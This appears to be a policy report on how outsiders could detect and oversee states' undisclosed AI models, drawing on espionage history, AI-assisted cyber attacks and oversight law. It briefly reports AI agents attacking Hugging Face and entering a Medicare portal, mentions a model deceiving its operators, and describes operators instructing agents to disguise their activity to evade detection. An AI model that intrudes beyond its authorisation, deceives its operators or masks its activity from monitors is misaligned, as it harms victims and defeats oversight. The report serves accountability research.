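A second source is most useful when it doesn't depend on the first. The Soviet Union received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two spies. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, having two sources reassured Soviet scientists, who expected to be executed if their first test failed, that the FBI hadn't planted the design.

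### The silence on fission in 1942

The best-known successful inference from institutions' conduct was made in 1942 by the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had co-discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. While serving in the armed forces, he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were working on a secret weapon. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building one.

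Flyorov's conclusion was correct, and the silence was unusually strong evidence for it. In 1939 physicists everywhere had been racing to publish on fission, so a normal drop in interest couldn't explain why they had all stopped. Even Flyorov and Petrzhak's discovery drew no American response. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes their colleague Igor Golovin as later recalling that this helped convince the Soviets that there was an American bomb project. Flyorov also knew the physics well enough to think a bomb was feasible. Someone who thought a bomb less likely to begin with could have seen the same gap and reasonably assumed that physicists had left for wartime radar work.

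But the silence began before there was a large project to hide. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a few physicists led by Leo Szilard tried to stop publication themselves in the spring of 1939, because they feared what Nazi Germany might do with the results. Enrico Fermi at first rejected the idea, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later, and the United States did not commit to building a bomb on an industrial scale until around the beginning of 1942. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have been right that physicists were worried about a bomb, but wrong to imagine a vast project.

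It is also uncertain how much Flerov's inference achieved. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* recounts that Soviet spies had reported on British and American work soon after the German invasion of June 1941. A Wilson Center summary credits both the scientists and the intelligence reports with prompting the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. The two kinds of evidence supported each other well, because a gap in the journals and a spy's report are unlikely to mislead for the same reason.

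Flyorov's inference from missing publications would be harder to make about AI today. AI companies already withhold many of their best methods from each other, so a gap in the literature could simply be the result of commercial secrecy.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected an accident with weapons, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Researchers could map where the victims had been only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they showed that these places lay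 in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

Western governments therefore suspected a programme but badly underestimated it. They learned its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992. The two men described a network of laboratories and factories with tens of thousands of staff, some of whom were preparing plague and smallpox as weapons.

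The deception worked because so much of the cover story was true. Biopreparat did make medicines, and a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for weapons, so anyone who judged each observation separately could always find an innocent explanation. The lack of proof was also weak evidence that no weapons programme existed, because outsiders had few ways of getting proof. Suppose a programme of this size had only a 20% chance of being exposed within some period. If nothing came out, an observer who had put the probability of a programme at 30% should have lowered it only to about 26%. A fine-tuned military model would present both problems, since the same chips and staff could be doing harmless work and outsiders would expect to see very little even if the model existed.

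Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues did not believe it and assumed the Americans had hidden the work better. That belief helped to justify the Soviet Union's own programme for two decades. Alibek changed his mind only after he visited former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991.

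### Iraq before 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed much of Iraq's nuclear weapons work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the inspection system of the time concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every hidden weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Western agencies didn't want to be fooled again, so they began the next decade already thinking it likely that Iraq was hiding weapons work.

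In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

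Some of the evidence for Iraqi weapons programmes was invented. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for germ weapons, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made them up. American analysts thought other sources had confirmed his story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of those sources as a fabricator. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Officials often cited what he revealed about the old programmes but ignored his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

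Other evidence was real but meant less than analysts thought. Satellite images seemed to show growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, partly because the United States had begun to photograph the sites more often. Anyone who starts reading an agency's job advertisements every week instead of once a year can make the same mistake.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. Suppose that, if Iraq had weapons, the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them before the war began. An official who was initially 90% sure that Iraq had weapons should then have gone down to 82%, and one who started at 50% should have gone down to 33%. Many officials instead took the empty sites as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. They could fairly argue that finding nothing proves little when the other side is skilled at deception. But they couldn't count it as evidence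 of weapons, because if a find would raise the probability that weapons exist, finding none has to lower it, however slightly.

Saddam Hussein made the error easier to make because he wanted the United Nations to believe that the weapons were gone, but also wanted Iran to fear that he had kept some. A state could do the same with AI by hinting at a secret model it doesn't have, to deter a rival or make it waste money. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that a state hinting at a secret model is reluctantly admitting to a real one.

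### When the watched know the list

Publishing a list of indicators shows agencies what to hide. An agency that reads it can keep its researchers publishing, recruit through contractors, spread its spending over several budgets and publicly ask for every company's model. *Signals in the Noise* anticipates the same problem in detecting AI agents. One of the clearest signs of an agent was an account active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no human could manage. An operator can now tell an agent to post only during office hours and to stop for lunch and holidays.

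Such management can make an indicator useless or even reverse its meaning. In the example at the start, 60% of agencies with a model showed the sign, as did 20% of those without one. If agencies with a model learn to suppress the sign until only 20% show it, the ratio between the two rates falls from 3 to 1 and the sign no longer helps to tell the groups apart. If they reduce it to 10%, the sign becomes evidence that an agency has no model. An observer who still uses the old ratio will then mostly suspect agencies that don't have one.

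The objection is strongest for conduct that is easy to fake. An official can praise commercial models in one sentence. Leaving thousands of analysts without the newest ChatGPT for months to seem behind would be a much greater sacrifice, so the chip shortage deserves more weight than anything Kosiba said on a panel. Faking also requires people to write the dull papers and disguise the invoices, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

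Observers could keep their list of indicators private, as intelligence services do, but then nobody outside could point out a bad ratio or a source counted twice. In the Iraqi case, that kind of mistake did more damage than any agency's skill at managing indicators. As a compromise, observers could publish the broad categories but not details such as which laboratories or suppliers they are following. Before they look, they can also write down what they would expect to see if a model existed and if it didn't, and show this to a critic. That makes it harder to treat whatever they find as confirmation.

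## What cyber operations can reveal

A state can keep a model on an isolated network, but an attack has to reach somebody else's computers, where the victim can study the traces it leaves. Security companies already use such traces to work out who carried out an intrusion. To find an undisclosed model this way, they would have to show that the attacker used AI, that the AI was not a known model, and that it belonged to a particular state. Each claim needs its own evidence and is harder to establish than the one before.

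| Claim | Evidence for it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used AI | Code that looks machine-written, fast work that adapts to results, recovered transcripts | Ordinary scripts, a large team, deliberate imitation |
| It was no known model | Developers find nothing in their records, and the output matches no open-weight model | A privately fine-tuned open-weight model, or unfamiliar software around a known one |
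| It belonged to a particular state | Records or insiders that connect the model to that state | Criminals, contractors, or a state using somebody else's model |

Linking an attack to a state's undisclosed model requires several uncertain judgments, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that an attacker used AI. If the attacker did, they think there is a 20% chance that the model was unknown, and if it was unknown, a 60% chance that it belonged to the state they suspect. The probability that this state used its own undisclosed model is then 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 11%.

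### Code that looks machine-written

In May 2026 Google reported that it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believes was made with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that bypassed the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google told the tool's developer, who fixed the flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals had made errors that probably interfered with the exploit.

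The script was full of explanatory comments, like an example in a programming textbook, and its layout was unusually tidy. It also contained a made-up severity score for the flaw, on the scale security companies use. Criminals have little reason to explain an exploit to a beginner or to grade it. Rob Joyce, who reviewed the findings before Google published them, called the clues "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", in a news report reposted by traeai. Google had further indicators but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't fully check the basis for its "high confidence".

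Google concluded that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The comments and the invented score are good evidence only that AI helped write the exploit, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot for the script. Google's report cites the type of flaw as evidence that AI helped find it. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login check but didn't cause a crash. Traditional automated tools mostly search for crashes and known dangerous patterns, whereas language models can detect a conflict between two pieces of code. A careful human reader can find such a conflict too, so the evidence that AI helped find the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it helped write the exploit.

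### Speed and variety

Software can issue commands faster than people can type. In October 2026 a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It used ARTEX, publicly released software that lets a language model run hacking tools, record its findings and divide the work among several agents. A CrowdStrike executive said that hacking by hand typically involves up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

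In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says that speed alone proves little, because ordinary scanning programs have worked this fast for twenty years. He recommends looking at what an intruder does next. An ordinary scanner works through a fixed list, while an agent can use what it found on one system to choose its next step on another, and try something else when a step fails.

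Kaspersky, another security company, could compare manual and agent-driven work within one campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they brought in an AI agent, it had full control of the network within three to four days, and one stage that covered several machines took less than an hour. The change of pace was informative because the target, and apparently the attackers, had stayed the same.

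The variety of an attacker's tools can also suggest that they used AI, since writing several versions of the same program used to take a lot of work. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes a spying campaign against governments in Central Asia that the security company Bitdefender traced from a single infection found in late 2025. The group had seven families of remote-control programs, five of them new to researchers, written in four programming languages. Two programs in different languages had nearly the same design, as if a model had written both from one specification. The developers had also left test code in one finished program and placeholder encryption keys in two. One of the keys read "change_this_key".

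Bitdefender has only medium confidence that SilkParasite's developers used AI to write these programs. A large team could produce seven families without AI, and people also forget to replace placeholders. The clearest sign of AI was in a fake document the group sent to its victims. It shows that someone in the group used a public-style image or text generator, but it is little evidence of how the software was written.

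### Why the traces fade

All these signs come from carelessness or from habits of current models, so they will probably become rarer. An attacker can delete the comments, remove the test code and replace the placeholder keys in minutes, or have a model do it. Later models may not make these mistakes. Investigators may already be missing better AI-generated programs. Bitdefender contrasts SilkParasite with an earlier group whose programs were mostly AI-generated, and mediocre enough to be easy to recognise.

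Attackers also use AI to change how their code looks. Google's report describes two malicious programs, linked to suspected Russian hackers, that contain large amounts of harmless code written by a language model to hide the harmful part. One checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. The other contains comments, written by the model, that mark certain blocks of code as doing nothing. A more careful attacker could remove those comments, and one trying to mislead investigators could add textbook comments and a false severity score to a program written by hand.

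Signs of AI use in an attack are becoming less informative, even when they are real. They narrowed the list of suspects when few hackers used AI, but criminals, lone hackers and intelligence services now all use it. An attack with an undisclosed model would leave much the same traces as an attack with a public one, so the traces are weak evidence of an undisclosed model (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

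An agent's speed is also easy to disguise, because its operator can tell it to wait between commands, though this would give up part of the advantage of using an agent. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) that criminals gain more from speed than government spies, who typically work slowly and quietly. A state with a good secret model would therefore probably be harder to spot by its speed than a criminal gang with a public one.

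### Ruling out the known models

Google's report rules out only one model, its own Gemini, and gives no reason. Google later told Bloomberg that it did not believe the criminals had used Mythos either, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. It has not said publicly which model they used. OECD's *Google Blocks AI-Driven Cyberattack Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2026), a machine-written summary, nevertheless states that the criminals used Mythos.

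Excluding two models leaves dozens of others that an attacker could have used. A developer can search its own customers' requests, but it can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. Suppose investigators start with a 60% probability that an attacker used a closed commercial model, 35% for an open-weight model and 5% for an undisclosed one. If every commercial developer then proves from its records that its models weren't involved, the probability of an undisclosed model rises only to 5/40, or 12.5%, because an open-weight model is still seven times as likely.

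Investigators could also try to recognise the model from its output. They would give many known models similar tasks and train a program on the answers to tell the models apart by their word choice, code layout and the order in which they try things. The program could then compare an unknown sample with each model. But it will name the closest match even if the real model wasn't in its training set, so it also needs a way to report that nothing matches.

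Even a reliable "no match" would be hard to interpret. Suppose the program reports "no match" for 80% of samples from unknown models and for 10% of samples from known models that run inside unfamiliar software. If the starting probability of an unknown model is 5%, a "no match" raises it to about 30%. The program would also tend to miss the undisclosed models that are easiest to make. A government version of Claude would probably still write like Claude, and a fine-tuned Qwen like Qwen, so the program might identify the original model correctly but miss the changes.

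Software like ARTEX makes it even harder to recognise a model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and to any service with a compatible interface, according to the software's documentation. ARTEX supplies the plan, the tools and some of the sequence of actions, so different models may behave alike when they run inside it. A victim also sees mostly short commands, which show less of a model's style than a page of prose.

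Investigators have failed to identify a model even with unusually good evidence. Vapor Panda's server intermittently exposed its files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the group's AI agents at work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The group mostly used DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions a second commercial model, which the company couldn't identify, according to Help Net Security.

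The Israeli security company Dream had a similar problem after it found an online archive of 1,395 files from an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The files showed that as many as eight agents worked at once, but Dream could not determine which model ran them. TechRadar's article described the agents as "eight open-source AI models", although the expert it quotes points out that Dream didn't identify the model. In both cases the simplest explanation is a public model that the investigators didn't identify, and neither company claimed to have found an undisclosed one.

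### Records that only the operator has

The company that runs a model can often see much more of an attack than the victim can. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to hack into other organisations' systems. Anthropic detected the group through accounts on its own platform. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes the operation as error-prone and noisy but sometimes successful.

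Google has also found hackers using its own accounts. It reported that APT45, a group that researchers link to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to test exploits for known flaws. A victim couldn't have seen this work, because it took place before any attack. A developer can see what the hackers asked, how often the model refused and which accounts made related requests, and can stop the work by closing the accounts.

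Outsiders lose all of this if a state runs the model itself. Open-weight models already pose this problem. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told Infosecurity Magazine, in *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, that China's open-weight models were running "well beyond anyone's oversight". Lee (2026) adds in *Dark models* that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their models, so even their online services may give outsiders no warning. If the model is undisclosed, only the state that carried out the attack would have a complete record.

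The published cases are a biased sample because they come largely from model providers that searched their users' accounts and from hackers who left files exposed. They don't show that most state hackers rent American models or leave their transcripts online.

Careless operators could still expose a secret model. The weights can stay on an isolated network, but some machine has to pass the model's commands to the victim's computers over the internet. If that machine also stores the agents' notes, as Vapor Panda's did, investigators who reach it could obtain many pages of the model's output, a far better sample than the commands alone. An intelligence service could avoid the risk by storing that output elsewhere, though this would make its agents slower and harder to supervise.

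Attacks by companies' agents are a better test of outside detection than most espionage cases, because the developer can eventually check who was responsible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. A company's agents also entered an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the public learned of it only in September.

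The Hugging Face case suggests that a capable victim can notice an attack by agents within days. Identifying whose agents they were required the developer's cooperation. A state whose own model carried out such an attack could stay silent, and surely would if the attack was deliberate.

### Whose model it is

Security companies usually connect an attack to a country through language, working hours, choice of targets, internet addresses and tools seen in earlier attacks. Kaspersky suspects Chinese-speaking operators in the African and Latin American campaign because of Chinese comments in the code and a Chinese online service. The operators also restarted their server mostly during business hours in the UTC+8 time zone. Bitdefender found a similar pattern in the times of 37 SilkParasite commands. Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share that time zone with China, so the hours support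 a Chinese origin only alongside other evidence.

Some evidence describes the victim instead of the attacker. In the Taiwanese case, the operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and the stolen files were in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan. Hogue-Spears points out that only the notes are evidence about the operators. He thinks they are evidence of an operator who uses the mainland's written language and has interests like those of the Chinese state, but don't identify a group or show that the state directed the attack. According to Lee, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had targeted its agencies but did not name an attacker.

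A skilled attacker who speaks Chinese may not work for a state. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes one Chinese-speaking person who used DeepSeek and free agent software to attack systems in Asia. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind an ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The scale of such campaigns is weaker evidence of a large organisation than it was before AI agents.

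AI can make one group's attacks look like the work of several groups, or the reverse. Investigators normally group attacks by the tools they share, but SilkParasite's seven malware families share few obvious features. Uren expects such variety to make grouping much harder. In Latin America, by contrast, Trend Micro found two campaigns that used strikingly similar AI-assisted methods but were probably run by separate groups. Shared tools don't always indicate a single group either. SilkParasite and Vapor Panda both used a program called BloodAlchemy, but Bitdefender warns that China-linked groups often pass tools to one another. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) notes that many attackers also rent their malicious software.

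Identifying the attacker's state would still not show who made the model. The Chinese group GTG-1002 used an American model, and the NSA, if press reports are right, has used another American model, Mythos, for offensive work. Even the language of a recovered instruction helps little, because a model trained in California can follow instructions in Chinese. To connect an undisclosed model to a particular state, investigators would need evidence from inside that state, such as an internal document, a source who worked on the model or a stolen copy of the weights.

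### What a feat shows about capability

What an attacker manages to do sets only a lower bound on its capabilities, because it may have kept its best tools for another target. If an agency has 500 zero-days and uses one, the victim learns about one. Similarly, a failed attack doesn't show that another attempt would fail.

The lower bound also applies to the people, software and model combined. Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents instructions at decision points, and in one case supplied data from an earlier theft that let them get in. The number of organisations compromised is also uncertain. CrowdStrike's report confirms activity inside nine. The company told the news site CyberScoop that the total was about 140, but it counted some of those with only moderate confidence. The group used DeepSeek and another commercial model, so even the higher figure gives no reason to suspect anything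 beyond the public frontier.

The Taiwanese attack compromised at least 85 accounts without any confirmed use of a zero-day. The agents got in through familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords. They also searched for unknown flaws, but only in sample code, and nothing they found led to a confirmed exploit on the real systems. Observers were impressed by how long the agents worked and how often they changed course, but good software can help an ordinary model do both. Such software may also partly explain the number of flaws that 360 claims its system has found.

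The importance of a hacking target doesn't show that the attacker used a secret model. According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, US officials told the New York Times that China-linked hackers had most likely breached American government systems, including sensitive networks used by the FBI and CIA. The hackers reportedly used ARTEX, a tool that anybody could obtain and that typically tries known flaws the target hasn't patched.

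A cyber operation would point to a model ahead of the public frontier only if public models with good software couldn't repeat it. Researchers could test this by giving several public models the unpatched versions of programs that a state had attacked with zero-days, without telling them where the flaws were. Suppose the public models normally find 40% of comparable flaws. The chance that they would miss all ten of a state's zero-days through bad luck is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But skilled people could also have found those ten flaws, as NSA hackers presumably found the one behind EternalBlue before such models existed. Researchers would also have to run the test quickly, because a public model released six months later might find all ten.

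A state with an excellent secret model also has reasons not to use it directly in attacks. It could use ARTEX or DeepSeek instead. Both are cheap, and criminals use them too, which makes an attack easier to deny. For a difficult target, the state could have its secret model search for a flaw on an isolated network, then have experienced staff write a short exploit and carry out the intrusion by hand. The victim would find evidence of a zero-day and a human attacker, but no trace of the model.

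## Who can supervise a secret model

Outsiders can seldom prove that a state has an undisclosed model, so supervision depends mostly on people the state lets in. Most AI rules give no one a right to inspect these models, because they apply to companies that sell models and exempt armies and spy agencies wholly or in part. These bodies answer instead to institutions such as legislative committees, inspectors general and courts, which mostly work under rules that predate AI.

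### The American orders of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns companies' models. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it gave officials 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" and a "voluntary framework". The benchmarking process measures how well models can hack, with a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". The framework covers 30-day government tests of such models before developers give them to "trusted partners". Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

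A developer can therefore decline, and the order doesn't require agencies to submit their own models. The order also puts the NSA in an awkward position, because the agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count, wants to use all of them, and hacks foreign networks as part of its work.

Outsiders can't check how the scheme works. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and only participating companies will get the details. The lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, thinks the benchmarks may never become public either. Hiding the benchmarks is reasonable, because developers who knew them could train a model to score just under the threshold. It is harder to see why the rules on confidentiality or on choosing trusted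 partners need to be secret.

One of the testing programme's rules has become known. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the White House told developers the programme does not cover models with published weights. An agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model would therefore start from a model the programme never examined.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tests unreleased models. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the newest agreements allow tests in classified environments. But CAISI's agreements, too, cover companies' models and not the state's. CAISI also lacks the staff and compute of a big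 technology company, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, covers the agencies' own models. It lets agencies "deploy commercially or internally customized AI technologies or develop AI technologies internally" when a commercial product doesn't suit their security or mission needs. This permits both customized commercial models and models that an agency trains itself, but it isn't evidence that any agency has trained a frontier model. Another clause directs agencies to buy models faster, with the aim of "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their staff have, presumably because the White House thought the staff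 had less capable models than the public.

Supervision under NSPM-11 runs up the chain of command. "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties. The memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little to laws that already forbid it, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both within 90 days. The public can't read the annex, so it can't know whether the annex sets stricter or looser rules for undisclosed models.

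NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance. The guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI and directed agencies to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact uses. The civil-liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The policy that NSPM-11 ordered could bring back the inventories, which would at least help inspectors know which models to ask about.

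### Congress, inspectors general and courts

The National Security Act requires agency heads to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed of all intelligence activities", which is broad enough to include spying with an undisclosed model. But the Act qualifies this duty with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and an agency could formally comply by listing the model as analytical software in a long budget document.

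Military secrets can be held more closely. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for the most sensitive special access programmes, in which case only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees are told about them. Those few legislators can't ask an outside machine-learning expert whether what they heard makes sense.

Legislators can also question the companies, but Trump made this harder in November 2026. He ordered federal contractors to consult the White House about congressional inquiries and to withhold any communications it considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. Agencies already needed White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. The expected investigations were mostly about money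 and had little to do with AI, but the order covers every contractor, including any developer that sells the government a model.

The administration argues that without confidentiality, officials "will be chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors", according to the order as quoted in HeadTopics' *Trump directs federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional requests*. The argument has some merit, because an agency that expects a company's emails to reach a hostile committee will tell the company less, including about faults in its model. But executive privilege protects deliberations and has limits, and a test result showing that a model deceives its operators isn't obviously a deliberation.

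Inspectors general are better placed than legislators to find a model that nobody has told them about. They work inside the agencies, can read classified files, and don't need a programme's managers to consent. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry on security grounds, but must then tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

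Courts become involved only when somebody sues, as Anthropic did. An agency that trained its own model would have no supplier to sue it, and people whose phone calls the model searched would rarely find out.

### The flaws a model finds

The United States does have a procedure for one product of a hacking model, the software flaws it finds. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, applies to flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known". An agency that finds one reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies then decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence or military use. Disputes go to the National Security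 Council, and each year the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

The process applies to a flaw whether a person or a model found it. But it covers only the flaw, so an agency can report everything its model finds without telling the board that the model exists.

The charter also has an exception for flaws that agencies can't freely disclose because of agreements with foreign or private partners. If a developer's contract restricted what an agency could reveal about the model's findings, the agency might try to use that exception. The number of flaws is probably the bigger problem. The board meets monthly, so an agency that found 5,000 flaws a year would bring more than 400 to each meeting. Officials would have to decide in batches, or let a model recommend which flaws to keep secret.

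Congress receives classified totals every year, with a short unclassified appendix. The first appendix to become public, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, showed that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had withheld in earlier years. It didn't give the number still withheld, so nobody outside government can check the claim that agencies disclose about 90%. A jump from 39 to several thousand would suggest that agencies had started using a capable model, but a restricted model like Mythos could explain the jump without a secret one.

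Executive Order 14409's clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches in "voluntary collaboration" with industry. It doesn't close these gaps, because the order doesn't require agencies to hand over flaws they want to keep.

### European exemptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law in force, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature the same year, is the first binding treaty on AI. Both exclude most of the subject of this report.

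| Text | Words of the exemption |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | "research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service |
| Convention, Article 3(2) | Parties "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect national security interests |
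| Convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." |

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose France's armed forces adapt a Mistral model to plan operations. The Act doesn't apply to their system, even if a private contractor runs it, but it still applies to Mistral's public model. If the French police later borrow the military system for ordinary criminal cases, that use falls within the Act's scope under recital 24. The Act therefore covers dual use on paper, but to enforce it, a regulator would have to find out that the police were using a system it never knew existed.

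The convention excludes national defence entirely, but a state that uses the national security exemption is still supposed to respect international law, human rights and its own democratic institutions. The convention doesn't give anyone outside the state a way to check whether it does.

Older European law fills some of the gap. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception needs "end-to-end safeguards", including independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. The ruling applies to interception whether people or a model read the messages. It would offer some protection against a European equivalent of Unit 8200's Arabic model, but not against a model that only searches for software flaws.

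### Whether a cyber model is a weapon

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The requirement applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare". China, Russia, France and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

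Whether a cyber model counts as a means of cyber warfare depends on what it does. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by a group of legal experts, defines the term broadly enough to include software designed for a cyber attack. But the experts mostly reserve "attack" for operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. A model that chooses a power station and disables it by itself would probably qualify, while one that reads intercepted emails would not. A model that finds flaws and writes exploits falls between these cases, and a state could plausibly call it a laboratory tool and review only the finished exploits.

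Legal review of a model's products, rather than the model itself, would be sensible for a tool whose products people inspect one at a time. It makes less sense for a group of agents that write a new exploit for each machine they encounter, because no finished weapon exists for a lawyer to review beforehand. The lawyer would have to review the model and its limits instead. That review goes out of date when the agency fine-tunes the model again, and Article 36 doesn't specify how large a change makes a weapon "new".

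American rules have similar gaps. Every quarter, the Pentagon must send the defence committees the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber capabilities "intended for use as a weapon", and it must report their use within 48 hours. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons excluded cyber capabilities entirely. NSPM-11 ordered an update of that directive within 90 days. An agency can avoid both the reporting rules and the directive by describing its model as a tool for espionage.

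Even in a thorough review, the state is checking itself, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish anything. Reviews may also get shorter. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth told Pentagon lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover cyber models, but ten days would be very little time to work out what one could do.

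### Company models that the government doesn't know about

The concern so far has been states that hide models from everyone else, but the America First Policy Institute worries about companies that hide models from the state. The government's access period under Executive Order 14409 starts when a developer plans to show a model to outsiders. A company could therefore use a new model internally for 60 days before giving the government the full 30 days of access.

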